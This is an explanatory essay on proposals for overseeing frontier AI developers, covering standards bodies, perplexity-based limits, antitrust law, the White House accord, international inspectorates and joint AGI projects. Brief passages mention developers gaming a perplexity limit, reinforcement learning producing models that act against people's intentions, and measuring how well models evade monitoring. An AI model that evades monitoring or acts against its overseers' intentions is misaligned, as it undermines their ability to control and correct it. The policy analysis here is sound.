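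A worldwide board would also need a standard to apply. Human rights law covers in detail when a company may restrict speech, but not whether a 1% chance of losing control of a model is acceptable. Yoshino and Lemos would let a board hold a company to its own commitments, provided that the company couldn't easily change them. That condition matters because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and a board that could apply only the current policy would then have lost that ground for stopping a training run.

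### Why no other company joined

Meta's board was supposed to become a model for the industry, and perhaps to serve other platforms directly, but none of them joined. People at several companies, including TikTok and YouTube, told Klonick that they didn't need a board because their reputations weren't suffering as Meta's had. Yoshino expects AI companies to wait for a crisis of their own too.

In the discussion with Frazier and colleagues, Yoshino gave other reasons why companies turned the board down. They worried about sharing confidential information with a body Meta had created, and they didn't want a competitor to get the credit. They could also read the board's published decisions for free. Yoshino thinks that if the board were starting today, every platform should pay for it from the beginning. He would expect Anthropic's rivals to refuse if it invited them to join its trust.

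A board that approved training runs would have less trouble with rivals copying its decisions for free, because much of its reasoning would have to stay secret. But companies would worry much more about confidentiality, for the same reason. OpenAI might let a board founded by Anthropic judge how ChatGPT talks about politics, but it would be far more reluctant to show that board its training methods.

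## A committee over all developers created by the companies or by one government

Meta designed its Oversight Board alone, and no competitor joined. In 2026 several of the largest AI developers began planning shared rules, and some of them asked the US government to impose rules on everyone. Both routes are quicker than a treaty, because a few companies or one legislature can act before the rest of the world agrees. But a committee that starts this way leaves out most of the people it would affect, and perhaps some developers.

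| Route | Who decides | What binds a company | Who it leaves out | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry standards body | Undecided, but the founding companies would choose the first rules | A contract, unless Congress makes membership compulsory | Developers that refuse to join, and the public | Talks between three companies |
| Joint limits on capability | Each company, for itself | Its own promise | Developers that make no promise | A proposal and a rival's reply |
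| White House accord | Each company's board, advised by auditors | Reputation | Developers outside the United States | Signed, with no real enforcement |
| US-led international forum | Governments, technical experts and others | Undecided | Countries that stay out or that Washington keeps out | A proposal |
| US regulator | A federal agency | Law | Foreign voters, and developers beyond the reach of US law | Several proposals, no statute |

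### A self-regulator for AI

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The idea came from Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who had called in July for an American organization to test the most powerful systems before their release. The three companies were talking before Amodei publicly called for coordination on September 12, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. By the end of the month, the planned body was reportedly named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

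Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA is a private nonprofit, but it can put a brokerage out of business by expelling it. Federal law bars most brokers from dealing with the public unless they belong to a registered self-regulator, which in practice means FINRA. Members must hand over records and answer questions when FINRA investigates them, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel those that break its rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of the rules and hears appeals. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC could review the decision.

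A body set up by three AI companies would have no such law behind it. The companies could sign a contract letting it read their records and fine them, but a company that disliked a ruling could resign and keep training models. American courts also refuse to enforce contractual penalties far larger than the loss a breach causes, so it would be hard to set an enforceable fine big enough to deter a company that stood to gain billions by breaking a rule.

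FINRA's history suggests how a voluntary body might attract members. Its predecessor began in 1939, but Congress did not require every broker to join a self-regulator until 1983. Before then, brokers had a financial reason to join, because members could give one another discounts and charge non-members the same prices as the public. AI companies could offer similar incentives. Google, for example, rents computing power to other developers and could give members better terms.

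But Congress had expressly allowed the brokers' discounts. The New York Stock Exchange once made its members cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas dealers without giving the dealers a hearing, and in 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that this violated antitrust law. An AI body that organized a boycott without similar permission would run the same risk. It would be safer for the US government to press developers to join, by buying AI only from members.

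Who sits on the body's board would matter as much as its powers. FINRA's by-laws give more seats to people from outside the industry than to people inside it, and reserve seats for both small and large firms. An AI body would need both rules to answer criticism from Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere. The Straits Times reports that Gomez accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and wrote that the dispute was over who would write the rules and "who gets to participate".

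Meta may not want to participate. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Without Meta or Cohere, the body would not cover all developers. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a FINRA-style regulator. They still might, but compulsory membership would require an act of Congress.

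### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

Companies could also agree on a limit without first creating a body to administer it. On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

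They did suggest a yardstick, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. To calculate it, a developer takes a text the model hasn't seen and records the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. Suppose the text has three words and the probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together, they make 1/64, and the cube root of 1/64 is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number instead, here about 1.39, and call it the loss. For both numbers, lower means better prediction. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.)

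Perplexity has some advantages. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained a good measure of progress while many tests of AI became obsolete. A perplexity limit would also catch many of the improvements that let a company train a better model with the same chips, which a limit on computing power would miss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also published the company's own perplexity figures, although he acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

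Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons why perplexity alone would make a poor limit.

His first point was that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what the model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

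Kaplan's second objection was that companies could easily cheat by training a model so that its loss looked worse while its abilities stayed the same. In the three-word example, suppose a developer taught the model to give the last word a probability of one in a million instead of 1/8. The perplexity would jump from 4 to 200, though the model might be just as good at everything else. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They think competent auditors would notice anything so crude, but that subtler changes, such as a new way of dividing words into fragments, might be hard to classify.

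The third objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

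Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about 52% of the speed of the best such models (with a plausible range of 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a limit. Ivanov isn't sure that it is, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

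Larsen and colleagues add that researchers would keep discovering better training methods that they weren't allowed to use. If a company then broke the limit, or if everyone agreed to lift it, capabilities could jump. They still support the limit, because it would allow more time and give companies a standard to improve on, but they want a reasonable third party to judge compliance. So even after everyone agreed on a number, a committee would still be needed to choose the test text, look for cheating and decide when a company's safeguards are good enough for the limit to rise.

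### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Even if the companies agreed on a limit, signing an agreement to keep to it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a promise not to train models above a certain capability until 2028. A customer who sued would have to prove that the companies had made an agreement, and the signed promise would prove it.

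The court would next decide how strictly to treat the agreement. Judges condemn some agreements, such as those that fix prices or limit output, without weighing their benefits. A promise not to make a better product for a year or more looks like a limit on output. If the court did weigh the benefits, the companies would argue that the promise made AI safer. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, when an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Companies that lost could owe their customers three times the customers' losses, and the government can prosecute the most blatant agreements as crimes.

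Courts are usually more lenient towards technical standards, so the companies could probably agree on how to test whether a model can help make a bioweapon. They would take a much greater legal risk by agreeing on how fast AI may improve AI, or on a long halt. But a committee over all developers is most useful for those decisions.

Antitrust enforcers have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers over an agreement to develop pollution controls together, alleging that they had used the agreement to delay introducing the controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies could likewise call an agreement a safety measure when its main effect was to spare them from competing.

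Publicly calling for a slowdown is legally much less risky than signing a promise. When Amodei called for one in September, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported him, The Straits Times reports. Their support is weak evidence of an agreement, since companies may lawfully reach the same view and even lobby for the same law. A signed limit would be much stronger evidence. It may therefore matter that Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that companies could adopt individually. If each company really decided for itself, there would be no agreement for the law to ban, but each would also be free to change its mind.

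Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support.

The mildest form of support would be guidance from regulators, which would make ordinary safety work less risky. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. But a favourable answer wouldn't stop private customers from suing, so guidance alone might not be enough for a joint halt.

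There are two ways around antitrust law that don't exempt the whole industry. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow an approved agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 so that companies could coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it to slow AI down would stretch its purpose and require a willing president. Alternatively, Congress could set the limit itself, so that the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement. Competitors that disliked the limit would have to obey it too.

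### The White House accord

Trump has so far preferred promises to limits. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he and the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI (part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord includes Meta and xAI, which OpenAI did not name as partners in the standards body.

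The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls" and to work with an "independent external auditor", who would assess whether the controls worked. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the reports from internal and external auditors. These steps are voluntary, so a company that skipped an audit would risk embarrassment but not a fine. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the signatories wrote only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

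Other laws might give the promise a little force. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, so a developer could be sued for claiming an audit that never took place. A developer that openly withdrew from the accord would probably be safe from such suits. The headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* includes the description "almost like a constitution", but constitutions normally establish who can overrule whom.

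The accord also puts a committee inside each company instead of one over all of them. Each board could read an alarming audit and conclude that it had to carry on because its rivals would. Members from around the world could still be useful on such a committee, since they would see the auditors' reports directly and could question managers about them.

Trump mentioned something closer to an all-developer committee, a group of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". He said he would consult the industry and choose someone to oversee the agreement. An overseer picked that way would depend on the president and might feel indebted to the companies. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump also promised on the day of the signing that the government would not limit AI's development, so it is unlikely that he wanted anyone to enforce a halt.

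### Altman's forum

The United States could also lead an international forum, which Altman proposed in the Financial Times in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Government representatives, independent technical experts and others would meet to set standards and analyse risks. Altman wrote that the forum could act as a "governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against unsafe racing. Nations and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology.

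Access is an attractive reward for a country with no developer of its own, but it is worth much less to Google, which already has its own models. To put pressure on developers, the participating countries would have to close their markets to models that broke the rules, which would probably require a law in each country. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement "the open question" and cites analysts at the Brookings Institution, who wanted the G7 group of rich democracies to accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

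The other members would also depend on Washington's goodwill. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to briefly withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order is encouraging for anyone who wants a powerful committee, because it shows that one government can make a developer act quickly. But Brazil or India might hesitate to join a forum if the United States could take away its main benefit without consulting them.

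### How the developers' plans for a US regulator differ

On June 2, the day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI had also published a plan for regulation within the United States, as Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Amodei and Hassabis published their own plans that summer. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, the three chiefs agreed that independent outsiders should test the most powerful models before release, and that a single US-led body should set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous.

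Amodei and Hassabis differed over how much power the government should have. Hassabis wanted a self-regulatory body, funded mostly by the industry so that it could afford first-rate staff and enough computing power for large tests. Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, the government agency that certifies aircraft. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block a model that independent testing showed to be too dangerous in one of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could make the other three worse.

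The two plans are closer on testing than this suggests, because Amodei would let private organizations run the tests if the government authorized and inspected them. The plans differ more in what happens when a company rejects the result. A federal agency could forbid the release, but Hassabis's body could do little more than expel the company unless Congress gave it legal backing like FINRA's.

Quartz reported that Anthropic's June framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but only if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of top speed could do that many calculations in about a month. Since many companies can get that much computing power, the framework would exclude small developers mainly through its financial thresholds.

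By November Amodei wanted more than the June plan, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and giving the government power to block training as well as releases. The power to block training fills an important gap in the June plan, because a model can do damage inside the company before anyone asks to release it.

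If a company produced a new generation of models every six months and stopped all development during a 90-day wait, each generation would take nine months and the rate of progress would fall by a third. In practice, staff would keep working with the older model, so the slowdown would be smaller.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would make regulation benefit the largest companies, which can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. An audit programme that cost $20 million a year would take 4% of a company's revenue if it brought in $500 million, but only 0.04% if it brought in $50 billion. Thresholds like those in the June framework would address much of this complaint by exempting most small companies. But they would also leave out smaller models that people can download and strip of their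 safeguards, which worry safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen note.

None of this had become law. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement.

### Who would gain, and who would be missing

The developers have a claim to help write the rules because they know most about how their systems fail and have the computers to test them, but they also stand to gain or lose from the result. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares.

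Expensive audits favour the leading company, because smaller rivals find them harder to afford. But a limit on capability holds it back, because it reaches the limit first and has to wait while the others catch up. Anthropic has also slowed down voluntarily. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei wrote in November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. The delay makes it harder to dismiss his concern as a sales pitch, but it doesn't show that he would be a neutral judge of where the limits should be.

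Many people in the industry seem to accept that they need somebody else to enforce the rules. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one is needed, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei has since gone further, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

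A US law wouldn't be universal either, because developers in China could ignore it unless they needed American chips or customers. If the American companies were six months ahead and a limit halved their speed, Chinese developers who kept up their present pace would catch up after a year. They might take longer, since they learn a good deal from American research. Once they caught up, the Americans would be under strong pressure to drop the limit. A committee of American companies could therefore be worth creating quickly even if it couldn't last, provided that governments used the year to bring the Chinese developers in.

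People outside the United States, about 96% of humanity, would have no say during that year. A body run by three American companies, or by one American agency, would concentrate power among a few companies or in one government, which OpenAI has written that it doesn't want to see. Congress could reduce the problem by reserving some of a regulator's seats for people from other countries, but it would have little reason to do so unless those countries could offer something in return, such as access to their markets or to the Dutch machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

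## A committee over all developers created by several governments

Several governments together could demand more from the United States than any one of them alone. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan has TSMC, which makes most of those chips, and the European Union has hundreds of millions of customers. These governments could press Washington for a treaty that created a committee over all developers, with members from many countries. The treaty would first have to settle whether companies keep their AGI.

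If companies go on owning their models and selling access to them, the committee is an inspectorate that licenses developers, examines their work and may order them to stop. In a joint project, governments instead own or run the AGI together and forbid everyone else to build a rival. An inspectorate leaves developers in competition, so it has to keep catching those who cut corners. A joint project ends the competition, but it also leaves no rival to restrain whoever controls the project.

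### Inspectors backed by chips

The usual model for an inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. It helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It owns no power stations. When it finds a country cheating, it can report that country to the UN Security Council but can't punish it.

Belfield (2024) describes an AI version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each country would first regulate its own developers. A company would notify its government before any training run above a threshold of computing power, and might eventually need permission, as rocket companies do before a launch. An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards and monitor whether countries and companies followed them. Like the IAEA, it would also help its members benefit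 from the technology, which would give countries with no developer a reason to join.

The main incentive would be access to chips. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries whose regulation the agency had certified. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly restricts sales of nuclear material to countries that don't accept IAEA safeguards. A country that lost its certificate couldn't rely on a stockpile for long, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years. It could regain its supply by complying.

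Chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. According to Belfield, each type of nuclear equipment under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. These suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Reports from six companies would be enough to start a register of who owns the chips. The rules would apply to roughly one chip in 400,000, so laptops would not need a licence.

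Critics of the IAEA comparison say that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree about AI. Belfield replies that tests will produce evidence of how dangerous the models are. Critics also say that the IAEA itself has failed, but Belfield replies that most assessments judge it a success. To the objection that software is harder to inspect than uranium, Belfield replies that training requires enormous and visible data centres. Belfield accepts that this holds only while training stays expensive. If a better method let a developer train a dangerous model on a few thousand old chips, an agency that monitored large data centres would miss it.

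The IAEA also took a long time to become the agency that people now want to copy. Its early safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, and it had no model agreement for thorough inspections until the early 1970s.

A more serious weakness is that the threat to withhold chips works best on the countries that matter least. It would put pressure on importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which Belfield expects to resent it. But most of the leading developers are American, and the United States is one of the suppliers. If the US government stopped enforcing the rules on OpenAI, the other suppliers would have to withhold chips from their most powerful ally, even though American companies had designed many of those chips.

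China's position is different because US export controls already deny it the best chips. The agreement could offer to let China buy them again, but this offer loses value as Chinese companies make better chips themselves. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely, given the hostility between the US and China and American fears of espionage.

A lighter version might be easier for the American government to accept. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify countries and leave national regulators to oversee the companies, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' air safety systems. Fewer foreign inspectors would enter American data centres, but other countries would have to trust the American regulator's account of what happened inside them.

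### How long a limit should last

An inspectorate needs a rule to enforce, such as a cap on the computing power anybody may use to train a model. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when governments should raise or abolish such a cap. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed the agreement, but that some country outside it might still catch up.

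Governments could agree on a cap without agreeing on its aim. One might want to prevent AI from escaping control, another to prevent an engineered pandemic, and a third to protect jobs. They would then disagree about when the cap had achieved its aim. Finke judges possible conditions for raising it mainly by whether they track the real danger. Finke also considers whether the conditions leave governments enough freedom not to be tempted to cheat, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, and whether earlier treaties have used anything similar.

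No condition does well on all of these. A fixed end date is easy to check and has many precedents, but developers could spend the years before it preparing to race ahead once it passed. A long period without serious AI accidents might only mean that the cap was working, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an accident. A council of experts could judge whether safety research had advanced far enough, but governments might weigh the risks differently and reject its verdict. Earlier agreements offer little help, since Finke examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set out particular conditions for ending the treaty entirely.

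Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would draft the conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse.

In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far, which took around four months. If an outsider with enough chips started building one, a member that gave notice immediately would be free to respond by the time the outsider finished.

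Because the agreement lasts five years and extending it requires consent, opponents of the cap could simply reject every set of conditions until the agreement expired. Governments could prevent this by keeping the cap until they all agreed to raise it. But then a government that benefited from holding others back could keep the cap in place indefinitely, and fewer countries would sign.

Large countries sometimes leave treaties. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has left the Paris climate agreement twice. An exit clause won't prevent a withdrawal, but it gives the other members some warning.

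### Joint ownership in 1946 and 1964

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Advisers led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors could not reliably police national atomic programmes. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all material that could be made into a bomb, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, one of the sites that enriched uranium for the first bombs. If no country had a legitimate programme of its own, any secret one would be a clear violation.

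The Acheson-Lilienthal report deliberately avoided the issues of punishment and the veto held by each permanent member of the Security Council, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Its plan depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan to the UN, was less trusting. He added specific penalties for violations and insisted that no country be able to use its veto to escape them. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the bombs first.

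On December 30, 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report that included Baruch's demand about the veto. The vote was ten to nothing, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *1946*). But Soviet participation mattered far more to the plan than the ten votes in favour, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947 (Department of Energy, *international control*). Haggling continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, according to a LessWrong post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*.

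Baruch's position on the veto made agreement harder, but a more flexible negotiator would probably have failed too. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either (Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*). *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons from the episode, including that radical plans for international control can win broad support, some of it weak or cynical.

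Joint ownership worked much better for communications satellites. Intelsat, the treaty organization that ran them, began in 1964 with an interim agreement between the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and provided global coverage by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

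The United States could have built the system alone. It chose partners because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and didn't want to leave the system to the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. To save time, American officials kept the negotiations away from the UN, where they expected demands for one vote per country. The United States began with about 60% of the votes and promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped its share at 40%.

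Forethought explains that the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but realized their technology wasn't good enough and settled for the best terms they could get. The Soviet Union rejected Baruch's terms less than three years before it had its own bomb. This suggests that a lagging country will join more readily if it can't catch up and will get something useful soon. Canada or the Netherlands might therefore accept a junior place in an AGI project. China is more like the Soviet Union of 1946, since Finke puts the leading American models only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

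### Two plans for a joint AGI project

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only organization in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed it in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project that would be closer to Intelsat and would hire existing companies to build AGI.

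| | MAGIC | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Make AI safe before making it more capable | Build AGI for everyone's benefit and stay far enough ahead to be able to slow down |
| Who does the work | Its own scientists, in one highly secure facility | One or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI |
| First members | Powerful countries, perhaps including the United States and China, and early supporters | The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea |
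| Largest training run others may carry out | 10²⁴ calculations | 10²⁷ calculations without the project's approval |
| Countries that don't join | No advanced AI chips | Benefits if they stop training frontier models, otherwise no AI-related trade |

Forethought's limit is a thousand times MAGIC's. A data centre that took a month to reach the threshold in Anthropic's June framework would reach MAGIC's limit in about three days and Forethought's in about eight years. MAGIC's limit would have ruled out even GPT-4, a 2023 model that now looks primitive. OpenAI used roughly 20 times that much computation to train it.

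Hausenloy and colleagues want such a low limit because they think it is too late to test a model once a company has finished it. MAGIC's scientists would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable ones, and if they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Companies could still make narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans.

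They leave aside whether governments would agree to this, though they suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans. They also concede that one laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many, and that recruiting scientists from around the world would make secrets harder to keep. Their compromise is to let every country join the ban but admit only vetted experts to the most advanced research. Most member countries would then have to trust a laboratory whose work they couldn't see, much as they now have to trust OpenAI and Anthropic.

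Forethought starts from what the US government might accept. The United States would have half of the project's data centres and 52% of the votes, though major decisions would need support from other members. Its partners would share the cost and secure its supply of chips. If the United States refused, they could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or close their markets to American AI. Forethought admits that such threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to act very differently if they believe AGI is close.

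Taiwan makes most of the chips, but Forethought would not include it as a founder, hoping this would make it easier for China to join. Taiwan and China could both buy into the project later.

A country could also benefit without joining. If it stopped training frontier models and did not attack members, it would be "in good standing". It would then get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries in good standing would also share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally between countries and half by population. If every country qualified and the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, Malawi would get about $390 million a year, or $18 for each of its 22 million people. It would have no influence over the project unless it became a member.

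The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population. Forethought acknowledges that this is unjust to most of the others, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop a single country from making all the decisions. It only tentatively prefers a joint project to well-regulated private companies, partly because the project could be bureaucratic and concentrate power.

As with Intelsat, the first terms would be temporary. Members would replace them within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's junior members gained bargaining power as their own technology improved, but AGI might weaken the junior members' position. Five years after the project built it, Canada might have nothing left that the United States needed. The junior members should therefore insist on permanent terms before AGI exists, even if this slows the negotiations.

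### Shares instead of seats

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes letting companies build AGI and letting people all over the world buy shares in them. Governments, pension funds and charities could also buy shares, including on behalf of people too poor to invest. In his most detailed example, an American company accepts investors even from rival powers, possibly with a 20% limit for any one country. The US government regulates the company but promises not to seize it.

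Bostrom has three main arguments for the company model. Property rights and company law are older and better tested than any organization that governments might invent for AGI. If powerful people in many countries own part of the company, they have a reason to protect it and perhaps less reason to race against or sabotage it. The model can also start at once because it resembles the present situation, whereas a treaty could take years.

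He also thinks shares would be fairer than a US government project, based on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's share ownership. If the United States nationalized AGI and every American had an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96, which is slightly more unequal. But an equal stake for everyone on earth would score 0, so the calculation is a better argument against nationalization than for shares. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but says they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives.

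Founders can outvote the public shareholders at Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta. Foreigners would therefore gain influence only if founders gave up some of theirs, or if companies sold shares with more votes, as Bostrom's example allows. The US government can also block foreigners from buying large stakes in sensitive companies, or restrict their votes and their access to information.

Wide ownership could make a dangerous company harder to stop. Bostrom wants influential people to have money at stake so that they will oppose a government that tries to seize the company. They would also lose money if a government ordered a two-year halt, so they would probably oppose that too.

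Some people will object that the model rewards the wrong people, since founders and early investors would keep an enormous windfall even if their work had endangered everyone else. Governments could tax part of it, but as Bostrom notes, most of the tax on a company's profits normally goes to the country where it is incorporated, which gives other countries a reason to prefer something like Intelsat.

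Bostrom leaves safety rules largely to governments and thinks an international framework might develop around the companies. A country could therefore buy shares to get some of the profits, but it would still need to join an inspectorate to get some control over the risks.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

Governments have many forums for discussing AI, but only a few countries take part continuously in the most important ones. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that up to mid-2025, companies and campaigners had joined many of these discussions, but governments kept the decisive role. Most of the resulting commitments were not legally binding. The European Union's AI Act is an exception, and it applies to foreign developers that sell their models in the EU. But it can't stop an American company from training a model for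 use in the United States.

The UN has created a scientific panel to assess the evidence about AI and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss how to govern it. Neither body covers military AI or can give orders to developers. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members over American objections.

The Security Council held a session with the heads of AI companies in September 2026. It is the only UN body that could order every country to accept inspections, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Baruch couldn't persuade the Soviet Union to give up its veto over atomic violations, and neither the United States nor China has an obvious reason to give up its veto over AI.

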